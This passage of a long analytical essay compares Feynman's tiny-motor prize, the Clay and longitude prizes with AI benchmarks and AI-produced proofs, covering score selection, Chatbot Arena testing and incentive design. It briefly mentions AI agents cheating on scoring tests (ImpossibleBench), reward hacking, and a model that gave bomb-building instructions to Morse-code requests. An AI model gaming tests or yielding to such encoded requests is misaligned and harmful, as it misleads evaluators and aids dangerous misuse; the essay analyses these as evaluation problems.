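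Using familiar tools hardly weakens these results as evidence of what AI can do. The models could not have found the answers in their training data, because nobody had found them yet. Reward hacking is also very unlikely when several independent programs check every step. The results cover geometry, algebra, computing, fluids and number theory, so they are unlikely to depend on a trick that works on one kind of problem. The main uncertainty is how to divide the credit between the models and the people who guided them, which varies from case to case.

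### What mathematicians want from a proof

There is a more serious objection to the results as contributions to mathematics. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the Riemann proof "doesn't answer it at all" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Alpöge had tried to produce a version in ordinary prose, but it reached 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it would take nearly three years at two minutes a page and eight hours a day.

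This objection is much older than the proof. The American mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a huge number of cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof. That complaint was about the work of two human mathematicians, so it can't be only a prejudice against AI.

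In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain why the problem has become much worse. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which people can grasp and build on. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated one without understanding its main ideas.

Feynman likewise assumed that a tiny motor would require a new technique. Mathematicians could treat a proof as a sign of understanding because they knew of hardly any way to get one without it. In the earlier formula, r was close to zero, and AI has raised it.

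De Toffoli and Duede also say that AI has not really solved the Navier–Stokes problem, because an answer is not a solution until people can understand the proof. That seems to me an unhelpful use of the word "solution".

Mathematicians have said for decades that Appel and Haken solved the four-colour problem, yet few people could claim to understand why their theorem is true. It is hard to dispute that much of what people wanted from a solution is still missing.

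A proof that people can follow would answer that point. By November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written one for the Euler equations, with heavy use of AI. De Toffoli and Duede have another argument, that mathematics is also about inventing concepts, asking questions and teaching. This is true, and no solved problem could answer it, but it concerns the purpose of mathematics rather than a fault in any particular proof.

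An unexplained answer may also do harm. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. He wrote that the answer itself had little practical use, because engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work, and that most of the value lay in what people would learn while looking for it. By late September, Brumfiel (2026) was reporting in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians had learned little from OpenAI's solution.

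Tao later added, in a passage Willison quotes, that even a rumour of progress on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" it. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas secret. Something similar happened without AI in the 1970s, when Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He had assumed they wanted answers, but concluded that they wanted understanding more.

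One remedy is to ask for the understanding directly. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invites people to use AI to explore arguments in number theory through the tenth discriminant problem. Mathematicians settled that problem in the 1960s, so nobody can meet the challenge just by supplying the answer.

### What the Clay prize requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in 2018, sets four conditions for a solution. It must appear in a suitable refereed journal or similar outlet, at least two years must pass, mathematicians around the world must generally accept it, and it must answer the official question. The institute alone decides whether a solution meets these conditions.

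The rules do not mention AI or require a new method. An earlier version had a passage about work that did not represent "a major advance in the field", but the 2018 rules have no similar passage. They require the institute to consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier insights, and allow it to share the prize with the people who had them.

That clause could matter for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize, in a line quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians. theHigherGeometer later imagined the money going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose programme had led to the success. Credit was also a concern when Grigori Perelman, the only person to have won one of these prizes, turned it down in 2010, saying that Richard Hamilton had contributed just as much.

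The institute's stated purposes are to show the public that mathematics still has important open problems, to encourage work on the deepest ones and to recognise historic achievements. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Millennium Prize Problems*, one board member also hoped the publicity would correct the "wrong idea" that computers would overtake mathematics, but the prizes have now publicised that idea instead.

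New methods are not among the three purposes, but the Clay Mathematics Institute expected them. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says that the problems are "not arbitrary puzzles akin to fiendish crosswords" and challenge people to develop new structures and methods. After the Riemann proof, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) looked ahead to "the required state of rigorous human understanding".

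The rules require general acceptance and never use that phrase. Mathematicians could accept a theorem because several programs have checked it, without understanding the proof. The institute now says acceptance "flows from understanding", which is a stricter reading.

The institute had expressed the same idea long before, which counts against the objection that this changes the standard after the fact. Its page on the Navier–Stokes problem explains that a proof is valuable because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". The rules also suggest judging acceptance by the articles and conferences that discuss a solution, and such discussion is easier to imagine for a proof that people can read. The stricter reading therefore fits the intent of the prize, although the wording of the rules doesn't require it.

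The institute has time to decide. Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof on the day Alpöge announced it, nobody could receive the prize before 20 November 2028.

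## Where does the comparison with Feynman's prize fail?

As with Feynman's prize, the sponsor of the Clay prizes asks for a particular thing, a proof instead of a motor, and the winner supplies it. Most AI benchmarks differ in that nobody needs the answers themselves, such as another fix for a Django bug that a programmer repaired years ago. This difference and four others limit how much the motor can teach about AI, though they don't all support the same conclusion.

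### An object and a sample

Feynman asked for a tiny working motor, and he had one when it turned under the microscope. A benchmark score, by contrast, measures only a sample of a model's work, and people use it to infer how the model will perform on other tasks. That inference can be wrong even if every question is sound and nobody has cheated.

The US standards agency NIST distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly. Generalized accuracy is the share it would answer correctly across the larger set of questions the benchmark represents. Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 questions right and would give the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 per cent, but its generalized accuracy is less certain, because a different 500 questions might have suited it better or worse. The standard error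 is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, so its generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5 to 83.5 per cent.

Even this range holds only if the 500 questions are a random sample of the larger set, and benchmark makers can rarely draw one. SWE-bench's tasks, for example, come from only 12 projects. NIST warns that evaluators may not make clear which accuracy they are estimating. Using 22 AI models and three benchmarks, NIST also showed that a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty can estimate generalized accuracy more efficiently than a plain average.

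A benchmark score is therefore weaker evidence than the motor was. This weakness disappears when the AI system's output is itself what somebody wants, such as a proof of an open conjecture. Feynman also relied on one inference, that making a small enough motor would require a new technique, and that part of his plan failed.

### One award and years of selection

Feynman paid for the motor once, and after that nobody had a reason to keep improving entries. But AI developers test one model after another on the same benchmark for years and publish their best results. Luck then raises the top score even when nobody trains on the answers, as in the earlier example of 20 private runs.

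The effect is easy to estimate if all the versions are equally good. If luck moves each score by a standard deviation of σ, the best of n scores will on average be:

true score + σ × mₙ

Here mₙ is the average of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. *Expected values of normal order statistics* lists its values for small n. For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. The table applies these values to versions that would each score 80 per cent in the long run.

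| Versions tested | mₙ | Best score, 100 questions | Best score, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 84.7% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 86.2% | 82.8% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 89.0% | 84.0% |

These figures are too high if the versions are all tested on the same questions. Similar versions tend to fail the same ones, so their scores rise and fall together, and picking the highest score gains less from luck. With Feynman's motor, σ was practically zero, so an oversized motor would not have measured 1/64 of an inch by luck, however many were entered.

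Versions usually differ in quality, so the top score also tends to belong to a better version. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overstatement in that case as σ × mₙ × √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. The overstatement is the same as in the first formula when λ is 0, and about two-thirds smaller when λ is 0.9.

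The distinction matters in the best-known dispute about private testing. Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's Arena score, and a model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57 per cent of their contests. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used data on two million contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that a few companies were testing many private versions of their models and could choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

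To test how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one.

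The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. After n votes, the standard error of an Arena score is about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that the best of 50 identical versions would gain about 18 points by chance. They use a rough approximation that puts the best score, on average, 2.8 standard errors above the mean. The more accurate value is 2.25, which reduces the gain to 14 points. LMArena's own analysis puts it at about 11. All three gains are small, since a model with a 14-point lead wins 52 per cent of the time.

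The larger figures in the dispute assume that the versions' true scores differ. For a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues estimate that choosing the best of 50 versions gains about 56 points. The more accurate multiplier gives about 47, and by Arbuzov's formula only four of those points are luck. The other 43 come from a better model, at least in the opinion of Arena's users. This supports *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on LMArena's side, which argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help select the best model. The note also objects, fairly, that Singh and colleagues chose the spread between versions themselves.

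Private testing probably inflates scores less than the criticism suggested, but it can still distort the ranking. A company that tries 27 versions can finish above a rival that enters only one, even if the rival's models are slightly better on average. LMArena says any company may enter as many versions as the site has room for. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes on it.

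Training on a benchmark's material can have a much larger effect than selection. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style requests judged by another AI model, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, slipped from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. LMArena points out that ArenaHard isn't the Arena itself, and practice at conversation is unlikely to teach a model many facts. Still, a reader who took the ArenaHard result as a sign of general ability would have thought the model had improved greatly.

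Arena still lets companies test several private versions of a model. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of a model tested this way stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release. The new votes reduce the effect of luck, because a version that was lucky in the first votes is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the next ones.

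Selection inflates the top score on a leaderboard even if every company enters one model and publishes everything. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect for 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random set of tasks and compared the winning model's score on that set with its score on the whole benchmark. After scaling the result to the full number of tasks, they estimated that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high.

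On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries, the figure was 0.9 points, much smaller than the 24-point gap between passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers. But the top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

After people have spent years trying to raise their scores on a benchmark, a score is weaker evidence than winning a one-time prize. But a popular benchmark is a better incentive because it keeps rewarding every improvement.

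### Causing progress and reporting it

Feynman wanted his prize to cause progress, and the only disappointment in McLellan's motor was that it used no new method. The AI case is better in this respect, because many benchmarks exist only to measure progress, and a lack of new methods doesn't count against a result on them.

Feynman's prize only had to get people working, so the motor didn't have to be typical of small machines. A benchmark is a measurement, and its scores will mislead unless the questions are typical of the work that people care about.

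Some tests serve as both prizes and measurements. The ARC Prize pays people to find new ideas, and its organisers also use the puzzles to compare commercial models. These purposes conflict because money and publicity encourage people to fit their systems to the test. Someone who only wanted an accurate measurement would prefer that nobody made a special effort on those questions.

### What the judge can see

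Feynman examined the motor himself, and he and McLellan ran it for most of an afternoon. Three hours at 2,000 revolutions a minute would be 360,000 turns, so he knew that the motor worked reliably. A single benchmark score doesn't show whether a model is reliable. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response by Princeton researchers to draft guidance from NIST, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. It argues that accuracy is necessary but not enough, and that evaluators should also make reliability a main objective.

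Outsiders may not know which model earned a score. Singh and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was no guarantee the model on the Arena leaderboard was the one the public could use. Feynman would have been in a similar position if McLellan had sent him only a letter giving the motor's dimensions. Arena now requires a company that launches a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

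AI evaluators can see more of how a result was produced than Feynman could. The finished motor didn't show how McLellan had made it, so Feynman had to ask. An AI agent leaves a record of the commands it ran and the text it wrote, which evaluators can search for copied answers or tampering. In October 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its reasons for analysing such records, with an early case study.

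This kind of checking is not yet routine. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a request for comments on its draft guidance, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge". For now, the lack of inspection makes most AI scores worse evidence than the motor was. This is probably the easiest of the five differences to fix, and an evaluator with full records would know more than Feynman did.

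### When a fail is the costly mistake

If nobody had built the motor, Feynman would have kept his $1,000. Some AI tests check for abilities that nobody wants a model to give to criminals, such as breaking into a company's network, and a developer may release a model because it failed such a test. The harmful mistake is then for a model to fail even though it has the ability, which corresponds to a low s in the pass-rate formula.

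Several complaints about AI results matter less when the concern is criminal use. A criminal doesn't care whether a method is new. A search that takes a lot of computing may be poor evidence of general reasoning, but it can still break into a network. An attack that usually fails may also be good enough. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of success at each try, a tester who runs five trials has a 90 per cent chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who makes 200 tries has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

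In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured how much ability ordinary test limits can hide. The usual limit is on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger token budgets than usual on five public benchmarks, and let them submit many answers to each task. The last two columns show the average gains in points. The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

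| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
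| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large.

The last column needs more care because McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit for its best answer to each task, and the same kind of selection can inflate a leaderboard score. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't. Without that feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. Which figure matters depends on whether the user can recognise success, as a hacker can when a password works.

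Models do much better in hacking tests when they have larger token budgets. AISI measures a model's ability by its 80 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes four times in five. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the horizon of the leading models from about two hours to 14. One of its tests simulates an attack on a network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

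An attacker may not need much skill to get these gains. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, without requiring particular technical sophistication from the person running the model.

Testers can also draw out more ability with better prompts, tools and software. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites the evaluation group Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools or supporting software often succeed with a better set-up. It concludes that a claim about ability which omits the set-up is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". GPT-6 Astra, for example, got a near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games once it could keep its earlier reasoning. Further training can matter as much. In the ArenaHard experiment, which didn't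 test anything dangerous, a change in the training data more than doubled the model's win rate.

Some developers have promised to allow for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to give a model extra training, improve its prompts and connect it to whichever tools help it most. The company also says its effort should reflect the resources of the attackers it is worried about. The reviewers gave this part of the framework 75 per cent, and wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers would have and how much computing power it would use for the extra training.

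No amount of effort can prove that a model lacks an ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. One model consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after the model's release. Developers are in a much worse position than Feynman here, because he could safely ignore everyone who failed to build the motor.

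### Guessing what existing methods can do

Despite these differences, the comparison still holds in one respect. A sponsor who sets a threshold has to estimate what existing methods can do, and even an expert like Feynman can get that estimate wrong.

AISI specialises in measuring what AI models can do, yet it quickly had to correct its own estimate. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat the projections again, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first estimate implies a little less than threefold growth and the second almost sixfold. Even the second estimate was based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and AISI has since found that the trend over the past year is about 60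 per cent steeper with a limit of 50 million.

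## How can a threshold be written so that meeting it shows more?

A sponsor who can't predict what existing methods will achieve can still set requirements for more than one number. Feynman's motor rule is a good test case because people have built many tiny motors since 1960, and we can check which of them would have qualified under a different rule.

### Three ways to rewrite the motor rule

Feynman could have asked for a smaller motor, such as one no wider than 1/256 of an inch (99 micrometres), the fourth step in his scheme of hands that build smaller hands. McLellan's motor was almost four times too wide for that limit, but another patient builder might have met it. The limit would also have excluded the 100-micrometre motor that Berkeley researchers made in 1988, even though they used chip-making methods, just the kind of new technique Feynman had hoped for.

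Feynman could instead have kept the size limit and asked for 20 identical motors. At about 50 hours each, McLellan would have needed 1,000 hours, or four years of lunch breaks. He would probably have become faster with practice, and a company could have hired several watchmakers, so this rule would make handwork more laborious but not rule it out. It might also have put off someone whose new technique was slow at first, as electron-beam writing was for Tom Newman, who needed about a month to write one legible page.

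The last option was to require a method. If Feynman had insisted on his mechanical hands, he would have ruled out work with a watchmaker's lathe, but also chip-making. A vaguer rule requiring only "a new technique" would have allowed chip-making, but somebody would then have had to decide whether McLellan's way of winding a coil narrower than a pinhead was new. Feynman wanted to avoid arguments about definitions.

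| Rule | Unwanted wins it shuts out | Unwanted wins it still allows | Good entries it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bigger than 1/256 inch | McLellan's motor | An even smaller motor made by hand | The chip-made motor of 1988 |
| 20 identical motors | One motor made by an expert in spare moments | A workshop full of watchmakers | A new technique that is slow or costly at first |
| Built by mechanical hands | Ordinary handwork of any quality | Hands that can make this motor and nothing else | Chip-making |

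Asking for copies looks like the best of these rules, because it adds much more work for someone building by hand than for someone with a good technique. In the earlier example, where one competitor in a thousand had a new technique, only about a third of the winners would have used one. Suppose that asking for 20 motors lowered the chance of winning from 50 to 40 per cent for competitors with a new technique, and from one in 1,000 to one in 20,000 for everyone else. Nearly nine winners in ten would then have used a new technique.

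### A prize that nobody has won

In November 1995 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit founded by the nanotechnology advocate Eric Drexler, announced the Feynman Grand Prize, which combined all these ideas. It offers $250,000 for two devices, a robotic arm and a simple computer. Freitas and Merkle describe the rules.

The arm must fit inside a cube 100 nanometres on a side, about 4,000 times narrower than the limit for Feynman's motor. It must move to any sequence of positions within a 50-nanometre cube, accurate to within 0.1 nanometres, which is less than the width of most atoms. It must make at least 1,000 accurate movements a second for a full minute, so one lucky movement is not enough.

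The computer is an 8-bit adder, which adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255 and throws away any overflow, so that 200 plus 100 gives 44. A conventional design needs 94 logic gates, and the whole adder must fit inside a 50-nanometre cube. The winner must supply 32 copies of each device, so that the judges can destroy some in testing and see that the winner can make more than one.

A carefully worded threshold can still be misreported. Semiconductor Digest's *Diamandis to chair Feynman Grand Prize committee* (2004) gives the adder's limit as "50-cubic nanometers", which is 2,500 times too small.

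The adder must deliver its answer as a pattern of raised bumps on an atomically smooth surface, which caused an argument within months. In June 1996 the programmer Finney (1996) complained in *Feynman Grand Prize comments*, a newsgroup discussion, that this requirement would exclude an all-electronic adder of the right size. The rules allowed electrical inputs, so such an adder would fail only because it lacked a clumsy extra part for making bumps. Finney pointed out that Drexler and his colleagues had never said mechanical computers would be best, only that they would be good enough to show what was possible.

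Another member of the group defended the bias. The sponsors wanted machines that could build things atom by atom, and an adder that produced bumps could control such a machine. If an electronics company won with an ordinary but very small circuit, the prize would not have advanced that goal, and cheap tiny electronics might give people less reason to pursue it.

Both arguments are good, because the sponsors had two purposes. Finney distinguished a prize for useful parts from a test of whether anyone could build complex things at that scale. For such a test, he wrote, a scale model of the Eiffel Tower would do just as well. The bumps make sense only if the prize is for useful parts, and in effect they require a particular method without saying so.

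He also noticed that a laboratory might make the 32 arms by positioning atoms one at a time with a microscope probe, yet be unable to make many more. Those arms could then help to build machines that copy themselves, so the prize would come at a useful moment. But if nanotechnology grew out of biology instead, with proteins doing the assembly, large quantities would be easy from the start and precision would come last, so the prize would be little more than an extra congratulation.

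These predictions remain untested because nobody has won the prize. In 2004 Foresight Institute's president, Scott Mize, said that no one had come close, and planned to re-examine the rules and probably raise the prize money. The prize is still $250,000, and the institute's *Feynman Prizes* web page, which lists the 2025 winners, describes it as "yet to be claimed".

The rules have therefore kept anyone from winning without the intended advance, but in 31 years they have also given the sponsors very little information about progress. The institute's annual awards have been more informative, though they rely on somebody's judgement, not a measurement, to pick whoever has recently done most for the field. David Baker won one in 2004 and Fraser Stoddart in 2007, and both later won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

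### The longitude reward

The British Parliament combined measurement with judgement in 1714, when it offered rewards for a way to find a ship's longitude, its position east or west. The extract in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3* lists rewards of £10,000 for a method accurate to within one degree (60 geographical miles), £15,000 for two-thirds of that distance and £20,000 for half of it.

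A navigator can find longitude by comparing the local time, taken from the sun, with the time at home, kept by an accurate clock. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so each four minutes of difference is one degree of longitude. For the top reward, the clock could be wrong by at most two minutes at the end of the voyage, or about three seconds a day over six weeks. According to Gould's *The Marine Chronometer*, the portable timekeepers of 1700 were not reliable to within three minutes a day.

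Parliament also wanted a method that was "practicable and useful at sea", as quoted in Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*, and it appointed commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, to decide. According to Gould, they could pay half of a reward once most of them agreed that a method was practicable and useful and kept ships safe within 80 miles of the shore. The other half was due once a ship had used the method to sail from Britain to the West Indies without exceeding the permitted error. The commissioners needed some freedom to judge because, over the years, people sent them a sundial, perpetual motion machines and a recipe for making putrid water drinkable.

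John Harrison, a carpenter who taught himself clockmaking, spent decades on the problem. His fourth timekeeper, a large watch now called H4, was first tested on a voyage to Jamaica, but the commissioners found that trial insufficient. On a second voyage, to Barbados in 1764, it kept time within the strictest limits of the Act, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*. The Board then recommended paying Harrison £10,000 once he had shown how the watch worked, and the rest, less earlier payments, once other makers had shown they could make similar watches. Parliament put these terms into law in May 1765.

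In his 1767 *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, Harrison argued that he already had as full a right to the £20,000 as any landowner had to his estate. He asked why the Act had specified a trial at all if the commissioners could always add conditions. Before the Barbados voyage, his son had tried to prevent added conditions by asking for a written promise that success would bring the reward without further trouble. Lord Sandwich, who was presiding, told him that such a promise would be "mere Tautology".

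The new law did not say how many more watches Harrison had to make or how anyone would test them. By his account, the Board took seven months to choose a number and another eleven to propose a trial. The watches would spend ten months at Greenwich with the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, and two months on a ship. Maskelyne had promoted a rival method based on the moon's position, and Harrison did not trust him to be fair.

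The Board had a stronger case than this suggests. Parliament had promised the money for a "Method", and one watch can guide only one ship. Maskelyne suggested that Harrison had hoped to collect the reward for accuracy alone, whether or not his invention could become "generally useful and practicable". In *Law and Longitude* (2009), the law professor Siegel concludes that the Board interpreted the Act reasonably and was not improperly biased against Harrison's method, and that the popular story of a cheated genius is unfair to the Board.

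Harrison's best reply was that more watches from his own workshop would show only that "I, who have made one Machine, can make another like it". He was right, and McLellan's extra motors likewise show only that he could repeat his own work. A copy made by someone else is much better evidence of a method. The Board had already ordered a copy from Larcum Kendall, a watchmaker who had heard Harrison explain the design. Captain Cook took Kendall's watch through tropical heat and extreme cold on his voyage of 1772 to 1775 and called it "our never-failing guide", according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia.

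Even this didn't make the method practical for every ship. Kendall was an expert with Harrison's original to work from, and the Board had paid him in advance without holding him responsible for whether his watch worked. Such timekeepers remained expensive until later makers simplified them, and ships didn't adopt them more widely until the start of the 1800s.

The Board was therefore right about how little one watch proved, but it treated Harrison badly. It announced the demand for copies after he had passed the trial, left the details open, and gave the testing to a man with a rival method. Parliament eventually paid Harrison more, though not everything he felt he was owed, and then rewrote the criteria for future claimants. If the 1714 Act had required a second maker to build a working copy from the inventor's instructions, Harrison would have known what he had to do, and the commissioners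 would have had the evidence they wanted.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

The voyage tested the accuracy of one watch, but the commissioners hoped for something every navigator could use. The management scholar Steven Kerr gave this kind of mismatch its best-known name in his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was universities, which hope professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research. Kerr thought this happened partly because managers are fascinated by objective criteria and so reward whatever they can count.

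In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why a stronger reward can make matters worse. If two tasks compete for a worker's time, paying more for the one that's easy to measure draws time away from the other. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

Suppose a team has 100 hours to improve an AI programmer. The team can work on passing tests or on writing code that maintainers will accept, but the benchmark measures only the tests. Each kind of work produces 10 × √hours points of improvement, so the first 25 hours bring 50 points and the next 75 bring only 50 more. Without a bonus, the team values both kinds of points equally.

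A sponsor then offers a bonus for test points. The team moves hours to the tests until one more hour is worth the same on either task. If the bonus makes a test point worth k times as much as a quality point, the team spends k² times as many hours on the tests as on quality.

| Value of a test point to the team (k) | Hours on tests | Hours on quality | Test points | Test and quality points together |
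|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bonus) | 50 | 50 | 71 | 141 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 89 | 134 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 126 |

Someone who saw only the test points would think that the bonus was working, although the team's total improvement is falling.

The example understates the benefit of prizes because it assumes that the bonus doesn't make anyone work longer. McLellan would probably never have spent those 50 hours on a motor without a prize. The bonus does no net harm in the second row if it leads the team to work 111 hours instead of 100, and in the third row the team would have to work 125. Strong rewards are most harmful when people are already working as hard as they can.

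In the model, the sponsor can bring the split back to 50 hours each by measuring quality too and paying the same bonus for it. If nobody can measure quality well, a smaller bonus for the first task may be better, and Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage with no bonus is sometimes best.

### What works for AI tests

Keeping the questions secret is the simplest protection against memorised answers. Hiding the scoring tests also prevents some cheating, and in the ImpossibleBench experiment it cut violations almost to zero. Secrecy protects much less against shortcuts, since the text-only model beat radiologists on held-out questions. Keeping a benchmark secret also stops outsiders from finding its mistakes. OpenAI's engineers found the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them.

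Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, but it takes a lot of work. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the original FrontierCode tasks. At that rate, a new set of 132 tasks would take over 5,000 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Scores on the new questions also can't be compared with earlier scores unless the makers run some of the same models on both sets.

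Altered copies of old questions take less work to write, but someone has to check that they are no harder than the originals. They are useful only in large numbers. If a model scores about 85 per cent, the standard error of the difference between two separate sets of 100 questions is 5 points, so a real drop of 5 points could easily be mistaken for chance. With 500 questions in each set, the standard error is 2.3 points. There is little evidence so far from strong models, though GPT-4o showed no drop on new picture prompts in an informal trial.

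Expert review has made the largest measured difference, but it takes a lot of work. METR needed 343 reviews, covering only 95 tasks, to find the 24-point gap on SWE-bench Verified. Experts also reject good work. METR's maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human fixes. If a prize required them to accept ten fixes out of ten, and their verdicts were independent, a programmer of that standard would win about 2 per cent of the time (0.68¹⁰). A sponsor who uses judges should therefore include work already known to be good, as METR did, and set the threshold relative to how often the judges accept it.

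Using several tests of the same ability helps if they have different weaknesses. In the earlier example, a system that passed a test that had a shortcut had only a 31 per cent chance of being capable. If a second test is just as flawed but has an unrelated shortcut, passing both raises the chance to 45 per cent. If the same shortcut works on both, the second test adds nothing. Requiring both tests also rejects more of the capable systems, because only 162 of the 200 would pass both, compared with 180 for one.

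A second measure can also expose a narrow gain, as the test of academic knowledge did in the experiment with Chatbot Arena data. Developers have to publish all the scores, though, or extra tests only give them more results to choose from.

The easiest fix is to write down, before the contest, what kind of win would meet the threshold without showing much. Feynman could have announced that he would pay for a motor made with existing tools but would not treat it as a sign of new technique. Scott Alexander and Vitor could have agreed beforehand whether robots were allowed in their pictures and how complicated a scene a model had to draw before Vitor would change his mind.

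Nobody seems to have measured how much such statements help. They would at least make it easier to tell a fair objection from an excuse. They can't cover surprises, such as empty replies that pass a customer service test. They may also give competitors a list of shortcuts, unless the sponsor changes the rules to exclude them.

### How much should judges decide?

Some sponsors try to avoid relying on judgement by writing a condition for every possibility. Thomas Axe, an Englishman who died in 1691, left £1,000 for whoever solved the longitude problem. Gould reports that Axe attached so many conditions that the money was practically impossible to win.

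Judges can deal with cases that nobody foresaw. Feynman could have rejected a spinning drop of mercury without a written rule about mercury. But the same freedom would have let him reject McLellan's motor for using old tools and keep the $1,000. Competitors have to trust that a sponsor won't do this, and they may not enter if they have seen it happen to someone else.

A sponsor can reduce this risk by choosing judges who have no stake in the result, fixing the trials and the number of copies in advance, and setting a deadline for the decision. Smaller interim payments also help. In 1737 the longitude commissioners agreed to give Harrison £500 towards a better clock, and AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025) lists such payments among the Board's useful innovations.

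The sponsor can also divide the money, paying one part automatically when an entry meets the measured condition and the other if judges think it also achieves what the sponsor intended. The 1714 Act came close to this, since the half for the West Indies voyage depended on a measurement. The Act failed to protect Harrison because the law of 1765 attached new conditions to both halves.

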